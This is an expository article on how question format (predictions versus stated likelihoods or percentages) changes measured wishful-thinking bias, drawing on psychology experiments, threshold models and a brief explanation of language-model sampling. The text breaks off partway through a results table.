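# How response format changes measured bias in forecasts and stated preferences

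## Predictions, likelihood judgements and stated preferences

A person's forecast of an uncertain event depends partly on how someone asks for it. Before a basketball game that cannot end in a draw, a researcher might ask a spectator "Which team will win?", "Which team is more likely to win?" or "What is the chance that Team A wins?" The spectator could answer all three from a single opinion about the game, but psychologists have found that people who want a team to win predict that it will win more often than they say it is more likely to win. Most research on this difference comes from the psychology of judgement. A newer literature, mainly from 2025 and 2026, puts similar pairs of questions to language models.

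An answer to the first question is a prediction, meaning the outcome the person expects. The other two questions ask for a likelihood judgement, meaning how probable the person says an outcome is. This can be a percentage, a point on a scale, or a statement that one outcome is likelier than the other. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) make much the same distinction in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of experiments on wishful thinking. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, also distinguish the likelihood judgement a person communicates from subjective probability, which is the person's internal belief. Researchers can observe only the likelihood judgement.

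### Wording and the number of answers

Response format means the wording of a question and the set of answers it allows. These usually change together.

| Question | Kind of answer | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Which team will win? | Prediction | Team A, Team B |
| Which team is more likely to win? | Likelihood judgement | Team A, Team B |
| What is the chance that Team A wins? | Likelihood judgement | Any percentage from 0 to 100 |

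If a study compares only the top and bottom rows and finds more wishful answers in the top one, the cause could be the word "will", or it could be the two-way choice, which may leave people no way to express a mild opinion. Comparing the top and middle rows helps separate these explanations because the wording changes but the number of answers stays at two. Park and colleagues built their sports experiments around this comparison. In one experiment, they also offered the "more likely" question with a six-point scale, which changes the number of answers but not the wording.

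The table has no row for a prediction on a sliding scale, and such a format is hard to imagine. An answer that Team A will "probably" win, or will win "with 70% confidence", is a judgement of likelihood or confidence. So the response scale can vary while the type of question stays the same only if the question asks for likelihood or confidence.

Both two-answer questions are forced choices, meaning the respondent must pick a listed option and cannot declare a tie, abstain or say "it depends". Someone who thinks the teams are equally likely to win can answer 50% to the third question, but she has to name a team in the first two, and her choice will depend on something other than her view of the evidence.

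### The 50% rule

The answers seem to be logically linked. With two possible outcomes, a person should predict the one whose probability exceeds 50%. Let p be the probability that Team A wins, so that Team B wins with probability 1 − p, and suppose that a wrong prediction carries the same penalty c whichever team it names. The expected penalty is then c(1 − p) for predicting Team A and cp for predicting Team B, so Team A is the better prediction exactly when p > 1/2.

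The assumption that both kinds of wrong prediction are equally bad matters, and the economist Charles Manski (1989) states it explicitly in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*. The paper analyses surveys that ask people to forecast their own conduct, such as whether they will be working next year. It also shows how much information a yes-or-no answer leaves out even when everyone follows the rule perfectly. If each respondent has a 51% chance of doing something, all of them will say "yes" and about half will not do it, even though nobody has made a mistake. The answer shows only whether the probability is above or below 50%, while a percentage would also show how far it is from 50%.

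Adding a third option does not clearly fix this. In the June 1987 US Current Population Survey, women could answer "uncertain" when asked whether they expected to have any more children. Manski points out that this answer is informative only if one knows the probabilities at which a respondent moves from "no" to "uncertain" and from "uncertain" to "yes", and respondents may well put those boundaries in different places.

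The 50% threshold also applies only when there are two possible outcomes. In a tournament with many teams, the favourite might have a 20% chance of winning and still be the right team to name, because every other team has a lower chance.

Researchers have relied heavily on the rule. In a standard overconfidence study, a participant picks one of two answers to a question and then rates how sure she is that it is correct, often on a scale from 50% to 100%. Park and colleagues explain that researchers omit the lower half because they assume that anyone less than 50% sure would have picked the other answer. A participant who picks Team A while privately giving it a 40% chance therefore cannot report that number, and the scale cannot detect whether people sometimes predict the outcome they consider less likely.

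People's predictions sometimes differ from their likelihood judgements. When people predict a long series of similar events, many spread their predictions in proportion to how often each event occurs, though they would be right more often if they always predicted the more common one. *Forecasting Abilities of Individual Petroleum Explorers* (Milkov, 2020) reports a survey of 104 explorers, who gave 7,068 answers about future exploration wells. According to Park and colleagues, many of these experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they put its chances below 30%. The survey did not assign the explorers a well to hope for, so it leaves open whether hope or something else explains these predictions.

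### What desirability bias is, and what resembles it

Desirability bias, commonly called wishful thinking, is a shift in a forecast caused by wanting an outcome. An overly hopeful forecast is not enough to show this bias, since people can be too hopeful for reasons unrelated to their wishes.

Krizan and Windschitl leave out of their review every study that merely finds a group of people to be overoptimistic, because people can be overoptimistic for reasons other than wanting an outcome. They give examples of three kinds. Someone may underrate her risk of a disease because nobody has told her what makes a person vulnerable to it. A roulette player may expect red after a run of black because of the gambler's fallacy, and would presumably expect it just as firmly with no money at stake. Some respondents place their estimates too high on a percentage scale for welcome and unwelcome events alike.

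Overconfidence means being more confident than accurate. A quiz contestant who is 90% sure of her answers but gets 70% of them right is overconfident, even if she doesn't care which answers are correct.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others approve of, is different from desirability bias. A supporter sitting among fellow supporters might say "we'll win" to gain their approval while still expecting to lose. However, one cannot always separate the two from a single reply. Park and colleagues include the wish to lend symbolic support to a preferred team among the motives that might push a prediction towards it, and a public show of loyalty falls somewhere between a hopeful forecast and an answer given to please others.

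Researchers on wishful thinking also mostly study outcomes that the forecaster cannot influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so her wish raises her chances and should raise her forecast, whereas an onlooker's forecast should not depend on who he wants to win.

There is much evidence that people reason their way towards conclusions they like, but Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, think forecasts deserve separate treatment because people eventually find out whether they were right. A person can go on believing indefinitely that a test she failed was a bad test, but once a game ends she will know whether she predicted it correctly. Knowing this, people may keep their hopes low to soften a possible disappointment, or not voice them for fear of jinxing the result. Wanting an outcome could therefore lower a forecast as well as raise it.

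### Why experiments assign the desired outcome

Outside the laboratory, people very reliably tend to expect the outcome they want. In the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. At most 27% of Hoover's supporters can have predicted a Roosevelt win, so the two groups differed by at least 66 percentage points. Krizan and Windschitl, who cite these figures, also report correlations of .42 to .68 between voting intention and predicted winner in later presidential races.

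This evidence does not show that voters' preferences caused their forecasts. What a voter has heard about a candidate can shape both. For example, someone who has read mostly about Hoover's competence has reason to like him and to expect him to do well. Expectations can also change preferences, as when people move towards the side they expect to win, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect.

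Krizan and Windschitl grant that adjusting statistically for what people know is conceivable, but they think it would be very difficult because the adjustment would have to cover the content of the knowledge as well as its amount. For example, two voters may know the same amount about a candidate, but one may have learned that he is thoughtful and the other that he is impetuous.

In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) studied preferences that people already held. They collected predictions from National Football League fans in every week of the 2008 season. The fans had incentives to be accurate and received plenty of feedback, yet they were as optimistic about their preferred teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers also used variation in which teams people liked and which teams played each other to argue that desire caused the optimism, which is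 considerably stronger evidence than a bare correlation. But the fans had chosen their own teams, so their preferences were confounded with whatever else comes with following a team for years.

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning preferences at random. In the basketball study by Park and colleagues, the experimenter flipped a coin to assign each participant to one of two teams and promised a candy bar if that team won. Because the assignment was random, the two groups knew much the same things beforehand, apart from chance differences. Any difference between their forecasts larger than chance would explain is therefore due to the assignment. For their 2007 review, Krizan and Windschitl searched published and unpublished work and found only 30 studies that varied the desirability of the outcome in this way.

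Random assignment also supplies a natural measure. The desirability effect is the share of respondents who forecast an outcome when they want it, minus the share who forecast it when they want the alternative. The subtraction takes care of the fact that one team may simply be stronger. Suppose that 80% of the people assigned to Team A predict that it will win, against 40% of those assigned to Team B. The desirability effect is then 40 points, however good Team A happens to be. Now suppose that other participants, asked which team is more likely to win, favour Team A at rates of 65% and 55%, an effect of 10 points. The format difference is the first effect minus the second, here 30 points. (These numbers are invented.)

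Randomly assigning people a team to hope for also draws their attention to that team, so the effects of desire and attention are hard to separate. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised people money if a particular football team, picked at random, won its next match. These participants gave the team a higher probability of winning than did others whose money depended on its opponent, which looks like wishful thinking. In a follow-up study, the researchers made one team salient without promising any money, and participants again judged that team more likely to win. They concluded that the apparent effect of desire might be only an effect of attention. A difference between response formats is somewhat less open to this objection because the same team is singled out in both formats, although predictions could still respond to salience more strongly than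 likelihood judgements do.

### Stated preferences, and answers from a language model

Questions about preferences also come in different formats. A stated preference is what a person or model says it prefers when asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person or model does, though Manski (2004) remarks that economists' use of this term has become imprecise. Choosing resembles making a prediction in that the answer names one option, while a rating or a price resembles a percentage. Here too the two formats can disagree, since people sometimes choose one gamble but set a higher price on another. The end of a game shows whether a prediction was right, and a long run of games shows whether someone's 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time, but no comparable event establishes which of two gambles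 a person really preferred.

How often a language model gives an answer can differ from the likelihood it states. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can produce "Team A" on one run and "Team B" on the next, so researchers often repeat a question many times and count the replies. The spread of these replies depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and the replies hardly vary. A count of 80 "Team A" replies in 100 runs should not be read as a likelihood judgement of 80%. The same model, asked for the chance that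 Team A wins, might write "55%", which under the 50% rule would be consistent with naming Team A on all 100 runs.

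## Why a category and a percentage can disagree without any wish

Suppose everyone in a crowd follows the 50% rule, predicting a Team A win exactly when they give it a better than even chance. Even if nobody cares who wins, the crowd's predictions and percentages can give very different impressions of how far opinion has moved, because a person's prediction changes only when their percentage crosses 50%.

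### How a threshold magnifies a small shift

Suppose the spectators' private estimates of Team A's chance of winning follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two thirds of the spectators put the chance between 40% and 60%. Half the estimates are above 50%, so half the spectators predict Team A.

Suppose a favourable injury report then raises everyone's estimate by 5 points. The mean is now 55%, half a standard deviation above the 50% threshold, so about 69% of a normal distribution lies above the threshold. The share predicting Team A has risen 19 points, from 50% to 69%, while the average percentage has risen 5.

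In general, if the estimates have mean m and standard deviation s, the share of people predicting Team A is

share = Φ((m − 50) / s),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table applies the same 5-point shift to crowds that start in different places, keeping s at 10.

| Mean estimate before and after | Share predicting Team A before | Share after | Rise in points |
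|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 40% to 45% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 50% to 55% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 60% to 65% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| 70% to 75% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

Belief rises by the same 5 points in every row. Only people who started less than 5 points below the threshold change their predictions, and there are many of them when the curve is centred near 50% but very few when it is centred at 30% or 70%. With a starting mean of 40%, the number of people predicting Team A nearly doubles, though the average spectator still thinks the team will probably lose. The share changes more when opinions are less spread out. Moving the mean from 50% to 55% would raise the share predicting Team A to 84% if s were 5, but only to 60% if s were 20.

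A researcher who asked half of the crowd for predictions and the other half for percentages would therefore record a 19-point shift in predictions and a 5-point shift in percentages. The same gap would appear if a promised candy bar caused the shift instead of an injury report, so the gap would not be evidence that wishes affect predictions more than they affect likelihood judgements. The threshold also makes individual predictions unstable, since someone at 51% would switch teams after losing only 2 points. A similar instability arises when language models judge which of two texts is better.

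The shift can be larger in predictions than in percentages and still be harder to detect, because predictions don't record how far each estimate lies from 50%. With the numbers above, a researcher would need about 1.6 times as many respondents to detect the shift in predictions as reliably as in percentages. Park and colleagues report that researchers usually find a clear desirability bias when they ask for predictions, but often find no significant bias when they ask for likelihood judgements. The threshold can explain why the figures for predictions are larger. But if people reported their percentages precisely, the threshold would make a significant result more likely with percentages than with predictions, the opposite of the usual finding. So something else must contribute, whether noise in the percentages or a real difference in how people answer the two questions.

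### The two formulas and the cut at the midpoint

For a response format f, the desirability effect is

D(f) = P(forecasts A | wants A, f) − P(forecasts A | wants B, f),

where each P is a share of respondents. The format difference is then

F = D(prediction) − D(likelihood judgement).

The subtraction makes sense only if both terms measure the same thing. Suppose people who want Team A to win put its chances at 55% on average, people who want Team B to win put Team A's chances at 50%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among those asked for predictions, 69% of the first group and 50% of the second pick Team A, so D is 19 points. Subtracting the 5-point gap between the average percentages leaves an apparent format difference of 14 points, even though the same opinions underlie the answers to both questions. The difference appears because D compares shares of people, while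 the 5-point gap compares average estimates.

One remedy is to split the percentage scale at its midpoint, counting every answer above 50% as a forecast of Team A and every answer below 50% as a forecast of Team B. The shares are then 69% and 50% in both formats, and F is correctly zero. Park and colleagues did this with a six-point scale, which has three points on each side and so no middle answer.

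A scale from 0% to 100% has a middle answer, and the researcher must decide how to treat people who choose it. Suppose that 20% of respondents in each group say exactly 50% and the rest divide equally between the two teams. Dropping the 50% answers, or splitting them evenly, gives a desirability effect of zero. If the same people had to name a team, those at 50% might all name the one they wanted. The effect would then be 20 points, and the difference between formats would come entirely from how people break ties.

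Splitting the percentages into categories does not remove their random error. If people add random error with a standard deviation of 10 points to their percentages but none to their predictions, the total standard deviation of the percentages rises to about 14 points. The desirability effect after the split is then 14 percentage points instead of 19. A researcher would find a 5-point difference between formats even though wanting Team A to win had moved opinion by the same amount in both groups.

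A question with only two answers, such as "Which team is more likely to win?", needs no cutoff on a percentage scale because respondents make the comparison themselves. It can give a different result from dividing a percentage scale into categories, because people sometimes rank two events differently when they compare them directly. Fox (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people favoured a familiar event over an unfamiliar one more often when they said which was more likely than when they gave each a probability. The proposed explanation is that people judging which event is more likely focus more on evidence for each event and less on evidence against it, and they find it easier to think of evidence about things they know well.

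Fox also found that people tended to judge both the familiar event and its opposite more likely than their unfamiliar counterparts, which is incoherent. If a local team is more likely to win its match than a foreign team is to win a different one, and neither match can end in a draw, the local team must also be less likely to lose than the foreign team. These comparisons involved separate events, so the effect may be weaker for two rivals in one game. Still, they are evidence that two ways of asking about likelihood can produce conflicting answers when nobody has been promised anything.

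The cut discards the distance from 50%. Answers of 51% and 99% both count as forecasts of Team A, as they would under the yes-or-no questions that Manski criticised. If hope raises supporters' estimates for a strong team from 70% to 90%, the cut hides the whole change. The same problem appears in a milder form in the bottom row of the table, where a 5-point shift moves fewer than 2 people in 100 across the threshold. A desirability effect of zero after the cut is therefore compatible with a large effect on people's confidence, particularly when one side is far ahead, so a study that collects percentages should report the averages as well as the shares, but use only the shares to compute F.

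### Guesses in a series

So far everyone has followed the 50% rule. People also break it when they have nothing to gain from either outcome, and the best-known case is probability matching.

If a light turns green on a random 70% of trials and red on the rest, someone who knows this should predict green every time and will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict green on about 70% of trials and red on about 30%. They are right when the prediction and the light are both green (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of trials) or both red (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). Their accuracy is therefore 58%, which is 12 points lower. If the more common outcome has probability p, the loss in accuracy is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never more than 12.5 points.

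Park and colleagues cite research on matching as a reason to doubt that people simply derive predictions from probabilities. That research also complicates the threshold model. If everyone in the crowd matched, the share of predictions naming Team A would equal the average estimate, and a shift from 50% to 55% would raise the share by 5 points, not 19. If half the crowd matched and the other half followed the 50% rule, the share would rise by about 12 points. So a researcher can't work out how much a prediction question magnifies a shift in belief without knowing how people turn beliefs into predictions.

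Matching concerns repetitions of one event, so a person forecasting a single game has no series over which to spread her answers. But people may well forecast several games at once, as they do when they fill in a tournament bracket. *The prediction order effect* (Silverman and Barnea, 2024) reports six preregistered studies with 7,955 participants, in which people were more likely to forecast an improbable outcome, such as an underdog win, later in a sequence of predictions than earlier. The effect persisted when participants could revise their answers and when they had incentives to be correct.

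Silverman and Barnea propose that people assume an improbable outcome is bound to happen at some point. This is often reasonable for a series as a whole. If five favourites each have a 70% chance of winning and the games are independent, the chance of at least one upset is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. People go wrong when they predict the underdog in the fifth game for this reason, because the favourite's chance there is still 70%. A forecaster could state all five probabilities correctly and still make this error. If the game with her preferred underdog happened to come last, a researcher could mistake the effect of order for wishful thinking.

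### Favourites that will probably lose

In a contest with many entrants, people often don't pick the favourite as the winner if it will probably lose, although it is still the best prediction. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, call this the low absolute likelihood effect. Absolute likelihood is the chance that an outcome will happen, such as 20%, and relative likelihood is how that chance compares with those of the other outcomes. Participants regularly predicted the most likely outcome when its absolute likelihood was high, but did so less often when it was low, even though they still knew it was the most likely.

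If one of nine runners has a 20% chance of winning a race and the others have 10% each, someone who names the favourite will be right 20% of the time, while someone who picks a runner at random will be right one time in nine, or about 11%. People respond to the absolute likelihood of the most likely outcome even though, as Sun (2024) notes in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, it does not determine which prediction would be most accurate.

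Sun and LeBoeuf propose that an event with no strong favourite feels hard to foresee, so people turn to arbitrary methods such as following a gut feeling or choosing at random. They tested this partly by trying to reduce the effect. Participants departed from the most likely outcome less often when encouraged to focus on relative likelihood and pay less attention to the low absolute figure. They also departed from it less often when advising someone else than when predicting for themselves. This last result is hard to explain by ignorance of the odds alone, since the adviser and the forecaster need the same knowledge.

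This explanation does not involve a wish, though a gut feeling could easily reflect one. It does not apply directly to a game between two teams, where the likelier winner must have at least a 50% chance. A team with a 52% chance of winning may feel about as hard to predict as a runner with a 20% chance, but that is an extrapolation from experiments with more than two possible outcomes.

Some disagreements may come from the meaning of the word "will". In research on uncertain quantities reviewed by Juanchich et al., people who completed a statement about what "will" happen tended to choose the lowest value on offer, even though it had only a 5% to 10% chance of being the exact result. A person who says that a battery "will last two hours" may mean at least two hours rather than exactly two hours, and that is nearly certain if two hours is the minimum. "Which team will win?" has no such second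 reading, so the problem matters more for forecasts of amounts than of winners.

### The oil explorers

Some petroleum explorers in Milkov's survey broke the 50% rule more clearly by predicting success for wells they gave less than a 30% chance. Most respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate and more than 16 years in the industry.

The forecasters' yes-or-no and multiple-choice forecasts about the eleven wells were on average only slightly better than random guesses, and their average probabilities barely distinguished the wells that found petroleum from those that did not. The percentages are therefore not a reliable standard for measuring bias in the other forecasts.

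The explorers may have wanted the wells to succeed. People who propose a prospect have reason to hope for a discovery, and Milkov found that participants who had generated the prospects or evaluated confidential company data on them made worse forecasts, on average, than those who had seen only the limited public information in the survey. *Exploration look-back analyses*, from Norway's petroleum regulator (NPD), describes both cognitive and motivational biases as well known in the sector. But familiarity could harm forecasts in other ways, such as by giving people many unhelpful details. With only eleven wells, a few surprising results could also produce the pattern, and Milkov calls the findings preliminary.

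An explorer might also predict success at 30% because she thinks the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let a be the penalty for predicting success when the well is dry, and b the penalty for predicting a dry well when there is petroleum. Predicting success has an expected penalty of (1 − p)a, and predicting failure has an expected penalty of pb. Success is therefore the better prediction when

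p > a / (a + b).

If the penalties are equal, the threshold is 50%. If missing a discovery is 7/3 times as bad as backing a dry well, the threshold drops to 30%. Companies drill wells that will probably fail because one discovery can pay for several dry holes. Explorers may carry this habit into a survey where neither mistake has a penalty. This is a conjecture about these explorers, but it shows how someone could break the 50% rule without being hopeful or confused.

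Some evidence also suggests that explorers state percentages that are too low. *Critical Comparison of Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes Using Open Source Data* (Milkov, 2021) covers exploration in Mexico from 2018 to 2021, where 59% of wells were geological successes but the average estimated probability of success was 37%. If an explorer who wrote 30% had understated her private estimate by the same 22 points, that estimate would be 52%, and the rule would give a prediction of success. If she had understated it in the same proportion instead, it would be about 48%, just short of the threshold. The study covers different wells and compares assessments with outcomes, not with private beliefs, so it can't show which answer misrepresented the explorers' opinions. But it is a reason not to assume that the prediction is the inaccurate answer when the two conflict.

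### Whether a finer format reduces bias

A percentage contains more information than a category, but a more detailed answer is not necessarily less biased. A belief distribution is more detailed still. A person divides the whole range of outcomes into intervals, such as "90–99" and "100–109" for a basketball team's score, and gives each a probability so that the total is 100%. Some psychologists have recommended this as a cure for overconfidence, reasoning that it makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

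In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2022) questioned the main evidence for this recommendation. Earlier experiments had asked some people for a belief distribution and others for a 90% confidence interval, a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. The intervals calculated from the distributions were wider and contained the right answer more often. But a person asked to spread probability across ten bins may feel obliged to put some in most of them, even some bins she considers impossible. This would widen the calculated interval without making her any less sure of her best guess.

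To remove this problem, Hu and Simmons asked everyone the same questions about confidence. Participants gave a best guess about a sports result or about the preferences of other people in the survey, and some also constructed a belief distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence from 1 to 9 and estimated the probability that their guess was right or close to right. In the first study, people who gave a distribution did not differ significantly from people who gave a confidence interval. The other nine studies also had a control group, which gave neither, and the table shows how people who gave a distribution differed from that group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

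| Study | What participants forecast | Confidence rating (1 to 9) | Estimated probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Football scores | +0.58* | +4.31* |
| 3, guess before distribution | Survey preferences | +0.34* | +4.18* |
| 3, guess after distribution | Survey preferences | +0.23* | +4.64* |
| 4 | Survey preferences | +0.04 | −0.95 |
| 5 | Survey preferences | +0.33* | +3.95* |
| 6 | Football scores | +0.54* | +1.67 |
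| 7 | Survey preferences | +0.25 | +2.80 |
| 8 | Survey preferences | +0.26* | +2.33 |
| 9 | Basketball scores | +0.44* | +5.44* |
| 10 | Basketball scores | +0.48* | +5.21* |

The effect was small, but it usually made participants more confident and therefore more overconfident. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence. Participants were already overconfident. In the second study, for example, their guesses fell within 5 points of the right score 37.7% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at 60.5%.

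In most of the studies where they could check it, they also reproduced the earlier finding that intervals calculated from belief distributions were wider than the ones people gave directly. So the same exercise made people look less confident by one measure and more confident by another. The calculated intervals were probably wide because people gave some probability to ranges they didn't think contained the answer. In the last two studies, some participants first ticked every range that might contain the answer and then gave a distribution, and more than 60% of them assigned some probability to ranges they had just left unticked.

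Ticking the possible ranges without giving them probabilities lowered confidence slightly in the eighth study, by a barely significant amount, and did not reliably change it in the ninth or tenth. When people ticked the ranges and then gave probabilities, their confidence rose again, although in the tenth study the rise in the 1-to-9 rating fell just short of significance. Hu and Simmons think that allocating the probabilities raises confidence, since considering all the possibilities does not seem to. Most participants put more than half of the total into the three intervals nearest their best guess, and they may then have taken this as confirmation that the guess was good.

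Another explanation they consider is that implausible alternatives make the favoured answer look stronger by comparison. In earlier experiments by Windschitl and Chambers, adding such alternatives made people judge a favoured hypothesis more likely and bet more money on it, but did not raise their numerical probabilities. The two formats therefore disagreed without a wish. However, this explanation fits the table poorly, because numerical probabilities rose significantly in five of the nine studies with a control group.

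All participants were online volunteers with no special expertise, and the effect shrank over several predictions. Hu and Simmons also note that people tended to give narrow distributions about sports scores and preferences, and that giving a distribution might lower confidence on subjects where people spread their probabilities more evenly. None of the studies assigned anyone a team to hope for, so they measured overconfidence but did not test how giving a belief distribution affects wishful thinking.

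Making detailed predictions about a sporting event can also make people's other predictions about it less accurate. Kelly and Simmons found this in 19 experiments covering 10,895 participants and 724 professional sports games (*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*).

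## Card-drawing experiments and the biased-guessing explanation

Much of the experimental evidence that wishes affect predictions comes from a card-drawing procedure that the psychologist R. W. Marks used with children in 1951. Cards are convenient for studying wishful thinking because the chance of each outcome is known and doesn't depend on what people want. If four cards in a shuffled deck of ten are marked, the chance of drawing a marked card is 40%. An experimenter can make a card desirable or undesirable by attaching money to it, and participants have no long-standing loyalty to the cards.

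### The marked-card procedure

The experimenter tells the participant what share of the deck is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose something, usually points or a little money. The participant then predicts whether the card will be marked, and someone draws it. The gain or loss depends only on the card, so the prediction doesn't affect it.

In Marks's version, which Krizan and Windschitl describe in their review, the marked cards were picture cards and made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a pack. Each share had two packs, and a picture card won a point in one and lost a point in the other. Marks asked the children what they really believed would happen. When only 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it won a point, and none did if it lost a point.

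Irwin (1953) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found a much smaller effect. Averaged over the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them, a desirability effect of 13 percentage points.

The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that a reward might make people more willing to say they expect something without making them expect it, partly because participants had no reason to separate their hopes from their expectations. Later experimenters gave them a reason to separate the two. Crandall and colleagues (1955) stressed accuracy and still found an effect, but only when exactly half of the cards were marked. Budescu and Bruderman (1995) paid small sums for correct predictions and found an effect with other decks too, though it was smaller than when half of the cards were marked.

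Another worry was that participants, who usually picked the card themselves, might have felt they could influence the draw. Budescu and Bruderman had the experimenter pick the card for some participants. Who picked the card did not affect predictions in two experiments, but it did in a third, where each participant experienced both arrangements and could easily notice the contrast.

### When people state a probability instead

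Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, tried seven times to find the same bias in probabilities. In four experiments, they showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. People did not give a higher probability when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of the experiments, their estimates were somewhat lower when the colour would win them money.

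Two more experiments used short stories about rivals, such as firms competing for a contract. Asking people to imagine that they held stock in one firm did not make them think it more likely to win. Promising people a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular contestant won slightly raised their estimates of that contestant's chances.

In the last experiment, Bar-Hillel and Budescu asked participants for the probability that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Participants who would get a lottery ticket if it did thought this no more likely than those who would get one if it did not. However, the researchers had promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments suggested that this may have suppressed any wishful thinking.

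These experiments did not collect predictions for comparison. Price and Marquez (2005) came closer to a direct comparison by using marked cards for both kinds of answer. In one study they asked for predictions and found a small but significant desirability effect. In others they asked for a probability, or for confidence on a five-point scale, and found no clear effect, even though they offered no reward for accuracy, which could have reduced wishful thinking.

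An older experiment by Pruitt and Hoge (1965), in which people forecast flashes of light, gave less clear results. Wanting a flash raised people's probabilities as well as their predictions, though not significantly when they were paid for accuracy. Krizan and Windschitl call the effect on probabilities clearly smaller than the effect on predictions, but their table does not plainly support this. The effect on predictions was about 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect on probabilities was 0.55 without the payment and 0.35 with it.

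### Pooling the experiments

Krizan and Windschitl combined these and similar experiments in a meta-analysis. They measured effects on predictions by the odds ratio, which is the odds of forecasting an outcome when it is welcome divided by the odds when it is unwelcome. A ratio of 1 means that desire had no effect. In Irwin's experiment, the odds were 61 to 39 and 48 to 52, so the ratio was about 1.7. For likelihood judgements they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and is 0 when desire has no effect.

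| Events | Answer | Samples | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgement | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Contests and other natural events | Likelihood judgement | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

When converted to the same scale, the results for games of chance gave a pooled odds ratio of 2.26 for predictions and 1.01 for likelihood judgements, a difference far larger than chance would explain. If half of the participants predicted a card when it was unwelcome, a ratio of 2.26 would mean that about 69% predicted the same card when it was welcome. The pooled figure for predictions excludes Marks's experiment, whose odds ratio of 15.9 was an outlier, and an experiment by Scheibe (1964), which found no significant effect but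 did not report the percentages needed for the calculation.

The effect of desire on likelihood judgements about chance events ranged from −0.63 to 0.55 across experiments, more variation than chance alone would produce, so the near-zero average in the table does not show that desire has no effect. For example, Biner and colleagues (1998) let people draw for a hamburger and found that hungry participants were more confident of picking the winning card. Krizan and Windschitl treated all the experiments as measuring one common effect, so the narrow interval around 0.01 overstates how much is known.

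The experiments also differed in their materials, rewards and instructions, not only in the question they asked. Most of the predictions were about cards, while several of the likelihood judgements were about grids or beads. Nobody had randomly assigned participants across the whole collection to one type of question or the other, so any of these differences might contribute to the gap. Krizan and Windschitl found no significant difference based on rewards or instructions for accuracy, though they had few studies to compare. They found no experiment that assigned people a preference and asked for predictions about anything other than a game of chance, so the bottom row has no counterpart for predictions.

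They suggested several reasons for the gap. Someone who knows that 40% of the cards are marked can repeat that number when asked for a probability. She may also think the experimenter is testing whether she understands probability, and take more care. Third, Price and Marquez proposed that people need a lower probability to predict a welcome card than an unwelcome one. Someone might then predict a marked card at 40% if it wins money but not if it loses money, while giving the same probability in both cases.

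### The biased-guessing explanation

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed that people are mostly realistic about the chances but guess hopefully. Their explanation has three premises:

- When a draw is close to even, or its result seems unknowable, a prediction feels partly arbitrary.
- When people make an arbitrary guess, they tend to guess the outcome they want.
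- A continuous likelihood scale removes the feeling of guessing, so hope has little effect on the answer.

Five experiments tested the biased-guessing explanation against the lower threshold that Price and Marquez proposed and against two other possibilities. One was that wanting a card makes "4 out of 10" seem larger. The other was that earlier experimenters, who knew which cards participants wanted and asked for predictions aloud, had unintentionally hinted at the answer they expected.

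To prevent such hints, a computer in the first experiment showed each participant what the cards were worth and recorded the predictions, so the experimenter knew neither. Fifteen undergraduates each saw 30 decks of ten cards. Every card had one of two marks, such as Y or Z, and one mark, the critical mark, appeared on three to seven cards in each deck. Drawing a card with that mark would win a dollar, lose a dollar or do nothing. The participant also earned 25 cents for each correct prediction but saw no results until the end.

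The second experiment repeated this and gave another group trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes a louder noise. Participants won or lost a dollar if a particular answer was correct, whichever one they chose. For the third experiment, the researchers replaced 12 of the 30 trivia questions with nearly impossible ones, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp.

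The fourth experiment used cards again, and the researchers randomly assigned 46 people to answer with either two buttons or a slider. Both groups saw the question "What is your prediction about which card was drawn?" The slider ran from definitely one card to definitely the other, with the middle labelled as equal chances. To compare the groups, the researchers divided the slider answers at the midpoint, as described in the previous section.

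The table shows how often people favoured the critical mark or answer.

| Experiment | It wins $1 | It does nothing | It loses $1 | Desirability effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cards | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 30.7* |
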